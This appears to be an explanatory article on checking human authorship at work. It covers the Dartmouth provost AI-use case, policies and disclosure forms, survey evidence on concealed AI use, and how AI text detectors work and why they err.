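# Verifying That Staff Wrote Their Own Work When AI Detectors Are Unreliable

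## What a claim of human authorship says, and why the finished text rarely proves it

Human authorship verification is the work of finding out whether the person who hands in a document composed it. Teachers and editors have long dealt with plagiarists and ghostwriters, but the problem changed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone could generate a page of fluent prose in a minute. An organization that now asks an employee "did you write this?" is asking for a claim of human authorship, which is the person's statement that they composed the text themselves, within whatever limits on AI help the organization has set. Most of the difficulty comes from those limits. AI detectors, which estimate from the wording of a text whether an AI model produced it, make mistakes. Even a detector that made none would leave much of the question open, as a recent case at an American college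 shows.

In August 2026 The Washington Post published a guest column by Santiago Schnell, then provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College, about AI cheating at universities. The news site Semafor ran recent guest columns through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which scored Schnell's as 100% AI-written. Schnell replied that he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and that the column came from his "own thinking" (ABC News, 2026, *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing*). The college's student newspaper then tested more of his work and reported a median score of 96% for the articles and opinion pieces he had published that year (The Dartmouth, 2026, *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’*).

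The score and the reply can both be true. If Schnell supplied the ideas and a rough draft, and ChatGPT wrote the sentences, then a detector would be right to score the prose as machine-written, and Schnell would be right to recognise the argument as his. Whether that counts as writing the column himself depends on the rule, and studying the column more closely could not settle it.

The college's president, Sian Beilock, appointed a committee to judge whether Schnell's conduct met the criteria of the publications he had written for. The committee chose not to use Pangram for its report, Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026). It concentrated on writings where the publisher had a rule on AI, records of AI use existed, and the published disclosure was missing or incomplete. For one of these, a chemistry paper, the college's logs of Claude, the AI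 model it provides to staff, showed that Schnell had asked Claude to correct the manuscript, fix computer code and produce figures after peer reviewers demanded major revisions. The publisher required authors to disclose such help, and Schnell had disclosed none. That was enough for a finding, so the committee never had to decide how much of the paper was Schnell's own work.

The same paper would have met the publisher's requirement if it had included a sentence honestly disclosing the use of AI. Under a ban on AI, it would have broken the rule even with disclosure. Under a rule that allowed only polishing, the committee would have had to argue about what counts as polishing. Schnell had already begun that argument when he told Beilock that the journal wanted disclosure only for developing a paper with AI, for substantive edits or for translation, and that he had done none of these.

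Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, use the word "genesis" for the history of a text, meaning whether a person, a model or a mixture of the two produced each word, and what prompt led to any machine contribution. A text's genesis is a fact, but whether it is acceptable depends on norms, so the same text can be acceptable under one definition of AI writing and unacceptable under another. They add that usually nobody records the genesis, and only the text itself survives.

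### From proofreading to full generation

An analyst who has to report on late deliveries could use a model in several ways. In proofreading, she writes the report and the model corrects spelling, punctuation and grammar. In polishing, the model rewords clumsy sentences but keeps each one's meaning and place, which produces AI-polished text. In restructuring, the model reorders her paragraphs or changes how the argument runs, though the ideas stay hers. She could also give the model a page of notes and have it write the prose. In full generation, she types a single line and the model writes the whole report, including the findings. In light human editing of AI text, she changes a few phrases in a generated report before sending it, which feels like work to her even though the model composed the report.

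Researchers divide this range differently. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes and draws its important line between surface editing, which leaves a text's organization and facts unchanged, and help with its higher-level organization. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) draws the line where the model adds an idea, question or sentence that the human neither supplied nor verified. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades each segment of a text by how it was produced, from fully human writing, through autocomplete and increasingly detailed prompts, to long conversations and automated pipelines.

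These schemes disagree because some measure the wording and others the content. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a common measure called the edit ratio, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer one. If a model replaces 150 words in a 500-word memo, the ratio is 0.3. Smoothing every sentence of the delivery report could score higher than that and do no harm, while adding one invented figure would score close to zero, even though most employers would mind it far more.

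Real documents also don't fit neatly on one step. Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write short texts in an editor that logged every keystroke and every request to a model. The 362 texts they kept were roughly 460 words long. On average, about half the words came from a model, and the text switched between human and machine passages about 23 times. The question of whether a person or an AI wrote such a text has no good answer until somebody defines what counts as having written it.

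### What the common rules forbid

Most rules on AI use ban it outright, allow it only for polishing, or allow any use that the writer declares. A declaration is a signed or ticked statement of whether and how the writer used AI.

| What the AI did | No AI | Polishing only | Any use if declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed once declared |
| Polishing | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed once declared |
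| Restructuring | Forbidden | Disputed | Allowed once declared |
| Drafting from a person's notes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed once declared |
| Full generation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed once declared |
| Light human editing of AI text | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed once declared |

These categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. A ban has to specify whether it covers the autocomplete and grammar suggestions in an ordinary word processor, since a literal reading would put nearly every office worker in breach. Rules that allow AI only for polishing are unclear about restructuring. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, permitted AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes in its position-paper track, and classed structural rewriting as borderline. It also required authors to state how they had used AI, so a policy can combine limits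 on use with disclosure. Where any declared use is allowed, the breach is failing to declare it, so the inquiry turns from the prose to what the writer disclosed and to whom.

Some organizations let the rule vary from task to task. The Dartmouth's *Q&A with inaugural special advisor to the provost for AI James Dobson* (2024) describes a traffic-light scheme from Cornell University in which red means no AI, yellow means AI with documentation, and green means free use. Under a green light, there is no claim of human authorship to verify. Dartmouth's own *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework* leave each course's expectations to its instructor. The college's position on its provost's published work was less clear, and in The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026) scholars complain that it lacked clear rules. To deal with this,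 the investigating committee applied the publishers' rules first, then the college's general codes of conduct.

### Why organizations ask

A sensible rule follows from the reason for having one, and the reasons pull in different directions.

Copyright is the most exact of them. In the United States, AI output is protected only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, according to *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). Prompts alone are not enough, but creatively arranging or modifying the output can be, and a human author who uses AI as an assistant keeps the copyright. The courts have so far required human authorship. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Court declined to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler,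 who had sought copyright for a picture that his AI system made on its own. A company that wants to own its manuals can therefore use AI to polish them with little risk, but it may have no copyright in manuals that AI generates in full.

In news and opinion writing, the concern is the reader's trust. Schnell's column is the first-hand example, since Dartmouth's committee found that he had broken the newspaper's stated policy by not disclosing his use of AI. Readers' reactions are a poor substitute for a disclosure policy. In the study of LinkedIn posts, AI-altered posts scored higher for trustworthiness and transparency when the prompt was more elaborate than a bare request to refine. So a text can seem more honest to readers when AI has done more of the work on it.

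Some rules against using AI are meant to keep material confidential. NeurIPS required its reviewers to commit to not writing reviews with AI because the papers under review were confidential. An employee who pastes a client's contract into a personal chatbot account breaks this kind of rule even if they then write every word of the summary themselves, and nobody could detect the breach by reading the summary.

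Professional responsibility concerns who answers for mistakes. *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that a court sanctioned a lawyer over fake citations, suspected AI use, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Invented citations are the lawyer's fault whether or not AI produced them. For factual reports, then, requiring staff to check and sign their work may serve an employer better than limiting their tools. Employers will still hear staff blame AI, and *‘It was the AI, not me’* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026) presents a lawyer's views on when to hold staff accountable for AI errors.

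The last category is tests of skill, where the text matters only as a sign of what its writer can do. Schnell's column made this argument about degrees, which he thinks should separate what students can do alone from what they can do with AI. A committee at MIT (2026) was told to look for new ways of assessing students and to propose a policy on AI, and soon decided that the faculty faced deeper questions. The workplace equivalents are writing exercises for job applicants and writing samples for promotion. Even help with restructuring can invalidate the result if the skill being tested is organizing an argument.

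### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about a claim of human authorship can come from the text, the writing process, marks an AI tool left, or the person's word.

Evidence from the text includes a detector's score, a chatbot's stock phrase left in by accident, and a comparison with the person's earlier writing. It is the easiest kind of evidence to get, but it addresses the narrowest question. *An analysis of AI-generated content*, a study of submitted research papers, notes that a detector measures writing style and cannot directly show whether AI played a part in other phases of the work. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* finds that text a model writes has consistent, measurable stylistic habits, while text it only edits does not. *MixDetect* (2026) adds that detectors built to sort human from machine text cannot measure degrees of AI editing, which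 enforcing a polishing-only rule would require. Dycke and colleagues found the detectors weakest when the rule depended on what the writer had asked the model to do.

Even a better detector could not show that a particular employee wrote a human-written text, because a colleague or a paid ghostwriter may have produced it. Dycke and colleagues considered a test that compares a document with its supposed author's other writing, but had to drop it because most of their participants had contributed only one unaided text. An employer with years of someone's memos on file is in a better position to run this test, provided the memos date from before the person started using AI.

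Process evidence means records of how a text came to be: drafts, version histories, typing logs, and AI tool logs. It decided the case of the chemistry paper at Dartmouth, but such records can be incomplete. Schnell gave the committee his college laptop but not the logs of his personal AI accounts, so the committee could establish only some of what he had done with AI. Similarly, a clean log from an employer's system doesn't rule out AI use on other systems.

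Some AI tools mark their output. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator builds into generated text so it can be recognized later. Under the C2PA standard, a file instead carries a signed record of its origin and editing, called a manifest. Both methods depend on the tool's maker taking part and on the mark surviving until someone checks for it.

A person's own account is the only evidence that covers everything, including the thinking, but it is also the easiest to slant. After the controversy broke, Schnell wrote to the chemistry journal that he had used ChatGPT for language, code review and consistency checks. He did not mention Claude, but it appeared in the college's logs, which made it possible to check his account.

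Every check can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a permitted, human-written text that the check flags as AI-written, and the false positive rate is the share of all permitted, human-written texts that it flags. A false negative is an AI-written text that the check misses, and the false negative rate is the share of all AI-written texts that it misses. The base rate, which doesn't depend on the check, is the share of all examined documents that break the rule. When very few people break a rule, many of the flags can be false even if the check seldom errs. Whether a flag is an error also depends on the rule. A flag on a report heavily polished with AI is an error if the employer allows polishing and correct if the employer bans AI, so an error rate means little unless one knows which texts the testers counted as permitted.

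### Evidence from outside employment

Most of what we know about these checks comes from conferences, publishers and universities, which receive many texts under one published rule and tend to publish what they find. Employers seldom publish their findings, and Dartmouth's review is unusual in setting out an employer's evidence against a named member of staff. Three differences limit how far the published findings apply to employers.

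An employer has better access to evidence of how a text was written than a conference, which receives a finished file and must ask the author for anything more. The employer generally owns the documents, laptops and accounts its staff used. Dartmouth could read the Claude logs because the Claude service was its own. Often, as at Dartmouth, the employer has also given its employees the AI, which makes an unwritten ban on using it hard to defend.

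Workplace documents also differ from the texts in Dycke and colleagues' collection, which are essays and short scientific pieces. One person wrote each text, working with a model in about three-quarters of cases and alone in the rest. A company report may have four authors, a template and paragraphs from last year's edition, so an error rate or base rate from student essays or conference papers may not hold for it.

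The penalties also differ. An author whose paper a conference rejects can send it elsewhere. Schnell resigned as provost and is leaving the university, according to Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), in which Beilock calls this his own decision. The committee was not running a disciplinary procedure and recommended no discipline, yet he was no longer provost within a day of its report. A false positive rate that is acceptable for a conference may be far too high where each false positive puts a livelihood at risk. Schnell's case also involved outside publishers with written policies, which most disputes over an internal report will lack. If the employer has no written rule of its own, an investigator can collect logs and scores and still have no standard to judge them by.

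## Asking staff to declare how they used AI

The easiest check is to ask writers to state how they produced a document when they hand it in. The declaration proves little by itself, since a writer can slant it, but it matters more if there is a dispute later.

An employer has to decide what its rule is before it can draft the form. A "polishing only" policy can leave it unclear for years whether restructuring is allowed, but the employer has to settle that to write a question about it. The form also tells employees the rules, so someone who signed it can't object later that they were unclear, as scholars did about Dartmouth's rules. Signing also makes the employee responsible for the document, including any mistakes an AI model made in it.

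Asking staff to declare their AI use mainly changes what an investigator has to prove. Without a declaration, the investigator has to show how much of a text AI wrote and that this amount broke the rule. If there is a declaration, the investigator only has to show that a statement in it was false, and a single log entry may be enough. Dartmouth's committee did nearly this when it compared the Claude logs with a chemistry paper that disclosed no AI use. A false statement may be careless, so it does not prove that the writer meant to deceive.

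Declarations also give honest writers some protection. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) point out in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* that authors make these statements before anyone accuses them, so a statement can serve as evidence if a detector later flags the work by mistake.

### A pledge or a detailed record

A yes/no pledge, such as "I did not use AI to write this", is quick to sign and suits an outright ban, but the word "use" is ambiguous. An employee who accepted a few grammar suggestions must either give the same answer as someone who generated a whole report or decide that grammar suggestions don't count. If she decides they don't count, she can sign the pledge in good faith even though her employer considers it false.

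A detailed declaration names the tools, the stages of work and the passages affected, so someone can check the tools against the company's logs and the passages against an earlier draft. The tool's name alone is not enough. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a survey at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in which 662 reviewers said they had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Of these, 636 named the tool, but the paper concludes that names and subscription types could not show whether a reviewer had followed the conference's rules.

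Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosing AI use was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.02 for generating synthetic data, 2.96 for writing or editing code, and below 2.5 for editing a paper for readability. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work and fell by nearly as much when the person did. Most respondents (71%) wanted authors to take responsibility for the result, but fewer than half wanted the model named. An employer has more reason to ask for the name, because whether the writer breached confidentiality can depend on which account they used.

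*The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how workers account for their AI use, suggests that rules should define the human participation they require. Workers tended to see AI as just a way to work more efficiently when the deliverable stayed the same, but held back where their own voice was at stake. Where possible, the suggested wordings below therefore begin with what the person did.

| Rule | Model wording |
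|---|---|
| No AI | "I researched, planned and wrote this document myself, without generative AI at any stage. I accepted only the spelling and grammar corrections that the policy allows. As far as I know, the same is true of material that colleagues gave me." |
| Polishing only | "I decided the content and order of this document and wrote the full draft. I then used [tool and account] to correct or reword sentences in [sections]. It added no facts, arguments or sources and moved no paragraphs. I checked every change and kept my draft." |
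| Any use if declared | "I used [tool and account] for [research, outlining, drafting, editing, translation, figures] in [sections], and for nothing else. I have checked the facts, quotations and sources in those sections, and I answer for the whole document." |

Each form should also state that a knowingly false answer is itself a breach.

### How often people disclose

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the AI detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram labeled 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers then looked for disclosures of AI use in 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found them in seven (3.5%).

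Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but false flags are unlikely to explain the result. Hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT before December 2022, and the detector flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from that period. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the newer articles, but it flagged about 17,000. The rate may be different for local news than for national opinion writing.

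It is harder to say how much of the silence was dishonest. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, so many of the writers may have had no rule to break. Pangram labeled about 43% of the flagged articles as mixed, and nobody can tell from the text of those articles whether AI drafted paragraphs or tidied them. One article that passed as human-written contained a quotation that the reporter had probably received from a source without knowing it was AI-generated. That is why the model wording for a ban includes "as far as I know".

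Opinion pages may be a closer match for Schnell's case. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the writers it flagged were occasional contributors. Russell and colleagues recommend that editors collect a statement about AI use with each submission.

For ordinary workplaces the evidence is what people tell pollsters, and the answers vary enormously:

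| Survey | Who answered | What they admitted |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG and University of Melbourne, 2025 | 48,340 people worldwide | 57% of employees hide AI use and present its output as their own |
| WalkMe, 2026 | 2,037 working US adults | 32.5% have passed off AI work as their own, down from 48.7% in 2025 |
| PagerDuty, 2026 | Office professionals | 66% have used AI tools they thought their employer did not permit |
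| Deloitte, 2026 | UK workers | Almost one in ten have used a tool their employer bans or would disapprove of |

The figures come from Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI*, Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026), TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* and Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). PagerDuty and Deloitte asked about similar behavior and got answers more than fifty points apart, so employers can't rely on any single figure as a base rate. People may also understate their own use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of why staff conceal AI, cites work in which people reported using it up to 40% less than they said others did.

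The software company Atlassian had a more encouraging result in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. It found that nearly 80% of 1,006 American knowledge workers are open with managers and peers about using AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other findings, because a person can tell her manager that she uses ChatGPT and still hand in a particular report as her own work.

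### ICLR's disclosure rule

For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of an LLM, both in the paper and on the submission form, and held them responsible for the LLM's mistakes. Papers that broke these rules could be rejected without review. But the instructions to authors, as quoted in a forum post titled *ICLR 2026*, asked for disclosure only where the model's role was significant enough to make it a kind of contributor. An author who had used an LLM only to polish her prose could conclude from those instructions that she didn't need to disclose it.

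Mohapatra and Pruthi used an AI model to extract AI-use disclosures from 19,525 ICLR submissions and found that 64% contained one. That is high for research. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a publisher's survey in which researchers said they left about half of their LLM use undisclosed. Nobody knows how many of the other 36% of ICLR submissions involved AI use.

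The disclosures were also rather thin. Authors mentioned editing, the kind of help readers care least about, in 96.5% of them and took responsibility for the result in only 23%. The same statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions. Overlap in authorship did not account for the repetition, and Pangram flagged the statement itself as AI-generated. The statement meets the formal requirements, but readers learn nothing from it about any one of the 95 papers.

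In November 2025 ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but it enforced this cautiously. It used detectors to flag papers for its area chairs, the senior academics who oversee reviewing, and acted only where the chairs found concrete evidence such as invented references. This protected innocent authors from detector errors, but an author who hid her AI use and checked her references ran little risk.

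ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use AI to submit, as evidence, the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between these and the final review as misrepresentation. A promise without evidence is easier to break. ICML's *LLM Policy* has reviewers declare which of two rules they will follow, and some broke the rule they had chosen. NeurIPS announced 178 rejections of position papers after using a detector to check its authors' compliance.

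### What honesty costs

People often think less of someone who discloses using AI. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, and a favorable view of technology reduced the effect only slightly.

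In a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, the same two researchers analyzed written interviews, then ran an experiment with invented scenarios and found the same pattern in a replication. They attribute the loss of trust to doubts about whether the person is working in the normal way, is committed to the job and is being authentic.

Atlassian's experiment is independent of theirs and closer to office life. In spring 2026, Atlassian showed 961 American knowledge workers the same email summarizing a business proposal, from the same imaginary colleague, and varied only a note on how the colleague had produced it. Those who read that AI had helped were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Participants responded better to a note saying AI had served the team and client than to one saying it had saved time, but they responded best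 when the note didn't mention AI. The experiment measured first impressions of a stranger, so a manager who has worked with someone for years may react differently.

The penalty for disclosing AI use isn't universal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that in advertising the effect went in both directions, though this evidence all comes from American, Dutch and British samples. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, describe a study in which machine-learning experts rated research abstracts higher when told how people and AI had produced them than when left to guess. In their own experiment, they gave AI reviewers 150 ICLR papers and changed only the disclosure statement. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings, but all six reviewers gave lower ratings, on average, when the statement said AI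 had done everything.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, found that detailed disclosures of AI use lowered trust and one-line disclosures did not, although the readers said they preferred having the detail available. An employer can avoid the loss of trust by keeping the full declaration on file and putting one line on the document. Mohapatra and Pruthi similarly suggest that conferences hide disclosures of language help while reviewers judge a paper, since these disclosures can reveal that an author is not a native English speaker.

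These findings give staff a reason to hide their AI use. Suppose that disclosing AI use reduces trust in an employee by *d*, that exposure after staying silent reduces it by a larger amount *e*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. If she stays silent, she loses *p* × *e* in trust on average, which is less than *d* whenever *p* is below *d*/*e*. If exposure does four times as much damage as disclosure, silence is the better choice for her as long as she expects to be caught less than a quarter of the time. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else damages trust more than disclosure does, but the factor of four is only an illustration.

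When few people are caught, staff who hide their AI use usually avoid the consequences that staff who declare it always face. Someone who keeps to a ban and writes everything herself spends longer on the work and competes with both groups.

### Whether permission and routine lower the cost

An employer can raise *p* by checking more, which risks accusing innocent people, or it can lower *d*. The usual proposals for lowering *d* are an amnesty for past use, clear permission for future use, and routine declarations from everyone.

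The best support for giving staff permission to use AI comes from Atlassian. Participants who said their own team celebrated AI showed almost no tendency to see AI users as lazy, and rated them as more efficient than colleagues who disclosed nothing. But participants described their teams themselves and were not randomly assigned to them. Atlassian adds that such teams cluster in technology-heavy fields, so their members may already have liked AI. A manager who announces that AI is welcome can't count on the same result.

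Routine disclosure has weaker support. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people lost trust in AI users whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary, and whether or not they already knew about the use. Requiring everyone to declare therefore probably won't remove the penalty, but it may make people more candid. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* makes an AI-use section compulsory in every 2027 paper, so having one no longer singles out its author. Authors must report help with tasks such as designing experiments or interpreting results, and the policy recommends that they report polishing. When Leysen and colleagues read the sections of 160 randomly drawn papers, none claimed to have used no AI, and 24 described AI doing research work largely on its own. Growing use of AI, rather than greater candor, could account for part of this,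 and some statements were too vague to show what the AI had done.

None of these studies tested an amnesty, so the case for one rests on reasoning. An employee who has hidden her AI use for a year can't fill in her first honest form without inviting questions about everything she wrote before it. A promise not to reopen old documents would remove that problem, though an employer would want the promise not to cover invented facts or leaks of confidential material.

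### Certification on the author's word

Book publishing has a public version of the signed pledge. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, licenses a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text was almost all written by people. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, AI may correct grammar at the word level, but a book doesn't qualify if AI rewrote full sentences. This makes the mark stricter than most rules that allow AI only for polishing. Authors verify their identity and sign a license guaranteeing that the claim is true, and they can be liable for damages if it is false. In March 2026 the Authors Guild opened the scheme to non-members, at $10 a title and normally no more than ten titles a year. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

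Even here the rule is not entirely clear, because the FAQ accepts AI for outlining and brainstorming only at a very high level, while the March announcement lists both among the uses that don't disqualify a book. An author who planned her chapters with a chatbot could sign confidently after reading the announcement but hesitate after reading the FAQ.

The Guild does not test manuscripts, because it knows of no truly reliable test. The publishing analyst Jane Friedman, in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, argues that a certificate without independent verification is not meaningful. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who are not fully truthful or who think their own AI use is acceptable. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that most authors are honest and that few would risk a large liability for a voluntary badge.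 According to the FAQ, publishers already rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original.

Rasenberger is right about contracts, but liability deters only people who expect someone to find proof. The Guild has no drafts or logs to search, while an employer often has both. But a novelist who used AI can choose not to apply for the mark, whereas an employee who used it and faces a compulsory form has to admit it, lie or refuse to sign. A workplace declaration therefore puts more pressure on people to lie and needs better evidence to support it.

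Friedman also describes a rival service, Verify My Writing, that checks manuscripts with the AI detector Pangram instead of relying on the author's word. It offers a seal to any manuscript that scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing, so the seal is only as trustworthy as the detector.

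## How AI text detectors work and how often they err

An organization that doubts a declaration can run the document through a detector in seconds for a few cents. The result is hard to interpret because the same product can perform almost perfectly in one test and badly in another. Pangram, which scored Schnell's column as 100% AI-written, flagged none of the human texts in several studies but up to 80% of a set of human texts that AI had reworded. Much of the difference comes from how detectors work and which texts they were tested on.

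Most detectors either score how predictable the words are to a language model or use a classifier, a program trained on examples to tell human text from AI text.

### Scoring how predictable the words are

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "please find attached the", it might give "report" a probability of 0.1 and "marmalade" one in a million. A predictability detector feeds a finished text to a language model and records the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the detector averages their logarithms:

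*L* = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

This is usually reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the power −*L*. Perplexity is easiest to think of as a number of choices. If the model gives every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, as though the writer had picked each word from four equally likely candidates. With a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity is 50.

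Low perplexity counts as a sign of AI because models mostly choose words they rate as probable, and models trained on much the same text tend to rate the same words as probable. But people write predictably too. A safety notice or weekly status report is likely to have low perplexity, whoever wrote it, because it resembles so many others.

Newer detectors of this kind try to correct for the subject. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes two open-source examples. Fast-DetectGPT takes *L*, subtracts the average of the values the text would have had if a model had chosen other words in the same places, and divides by their spread. A high score means the text is more predictable than its subject requires. Binoculars corrects by comparing the probabilities from one language model with those from a closely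 related one.

These detectors need no training examples, and an employer can run them on its own computers without sending confidential documents to anyone. Their results depend heavily on the threshold, the score above which they flag a document. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, all by people writing English as a second language. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. At that threshold, the four simplest detectors flagged more than 99% of the documents, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% and Binoculars flagged almost none. Saha and colleagues set Fast-DetectGPT's threshold so that it flagged none of a sample of old human-written peer reviews, and it then flagged only 0.2% of other human reviews. The difference in texts may explain part of the gap, but an employer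 that keeps a free detector's default setting could get either result.

### Training a classifier on matched pairs

Pangram and GPTZero, the commercial detectors that most of the recent studies test, are classifiers. Their makers keep many details private, but the method is broadly known. The developers collect texts that people wrote and have AI models write a counterpart to each, closely matched in subject and length, which Pangram's developers call a mirror. They then train a neural network to predict which texts came from a model. Because the two versions are so similar, the network has to rely mostly on differences in wording.

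Pangram adds a step called negative mining. The developers run the trained network over more human texts, collect the ones it wrongly flags, make AI mirrors of those and retrain the network. This teaches it to recognize human writing that it would otherwise mistake for AI.

GPTZero calculates a probability for each of three labels, "AI", "mixed" and "human", and reports the most probable one. Pangram's short verdict uses the same labels. Pangram divides long documents into windows of text and judges each one separately, so an error rate measured on short texts applies to each window of a long report, not the whole report.

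A classifier's accuracy also depends on which AI models wrote the AI text it was trained on. Saha and colleagues showed this by training their own classifier on peer reviews. When the test reviews came from the same AI models as the training reviews, it caught at least 99.9% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the human reviews that AI had only polished. It did better than either commercial product. They then repeated the training, leaving out one AI model each time. Without Qwen, a Chinese model, false flags on polished reviews rose to 11.5%. Without Llama, from Meta, the classifier caught only 86% to 92% of the reviews Llama wrote. A detector can therefore get worse when a new chatbot comes out, until its maker retrains it, and its customers may not notice.

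A plagiarism checker can point to the source a writer copied, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that AI detectors cannot cite this kind of evidence, so nobody can check a verdict against anything outside the detector. The paper adds that people often read the probability a detector reports as its degree of certainty, which can be misleading.

### Why the score is about style

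AI detectors respond mainly to traits that models acquire when they are trained to be assistants. A developer first trains a base model, which only continues whatever text it receives, and then trains it further to be a helpful assistant, the version most people use. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of the same models the same human-written openings of essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations of about the same length as the human original. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistant versions' texts but only 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% of the assistant versions' texts and 2.9% of the base models' texts.

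Machines wrote all of these continuations, so a detector of machine authorship should have flagged both sets. Pangram and GPTZero mainly detected the polished, regular style that models acquire when developers turn them into assistants. This makes little difference to an employer, whose staff will nearly all be using assistants. But it means the score measures how closely a text resembles an assistant's prose, and a person's prose can resemble it too.

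The score is even less informative about who had the ideas. Saha and colleagues took the main points of human peer reviews, about 163 words on average, and had a model expand them into full reviews of about 679 words. Pangram labeled 92.6% of these "AI" and only 5.8% "mixed", although the main judgments were a person's. An employee who gives a chatbot a page of her own findings and asks it to write the report should expect the same label. The label would be right about the wording but wouldn't show whether she had done the analysis. If a chatbot instead worked out the whole argument and she wrote it up in her own words, a detector would probably be less likely to flag the report, because the wording would be hers.

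In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) also conclude from their own tests that detector scores respond to traces of an AI model in the wording and cannot show how much of the ideas, analysis or effort came from the author.

### Text that is all human or all AI

Detectors do best on texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They had four AI models write counterparts of similar length and ran everything through three commercial detectors and an old open-source one. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%.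 The open-source detector, trained on output from the much older GPT-2, flagged 95%.

Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. GPTZero did about as well. At the same threshold, OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4. A low false positive rate alone therefore doesn't make a detector useful.

Jabarian and Imas also tested each detector at its best threshold for each genre. The error rates were mostly low, but this method makes the detectors look more accurate than they are, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages they then tested. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. To find the best threshold for its own memos, an employer would need a collection of memos whose origin it already knew.

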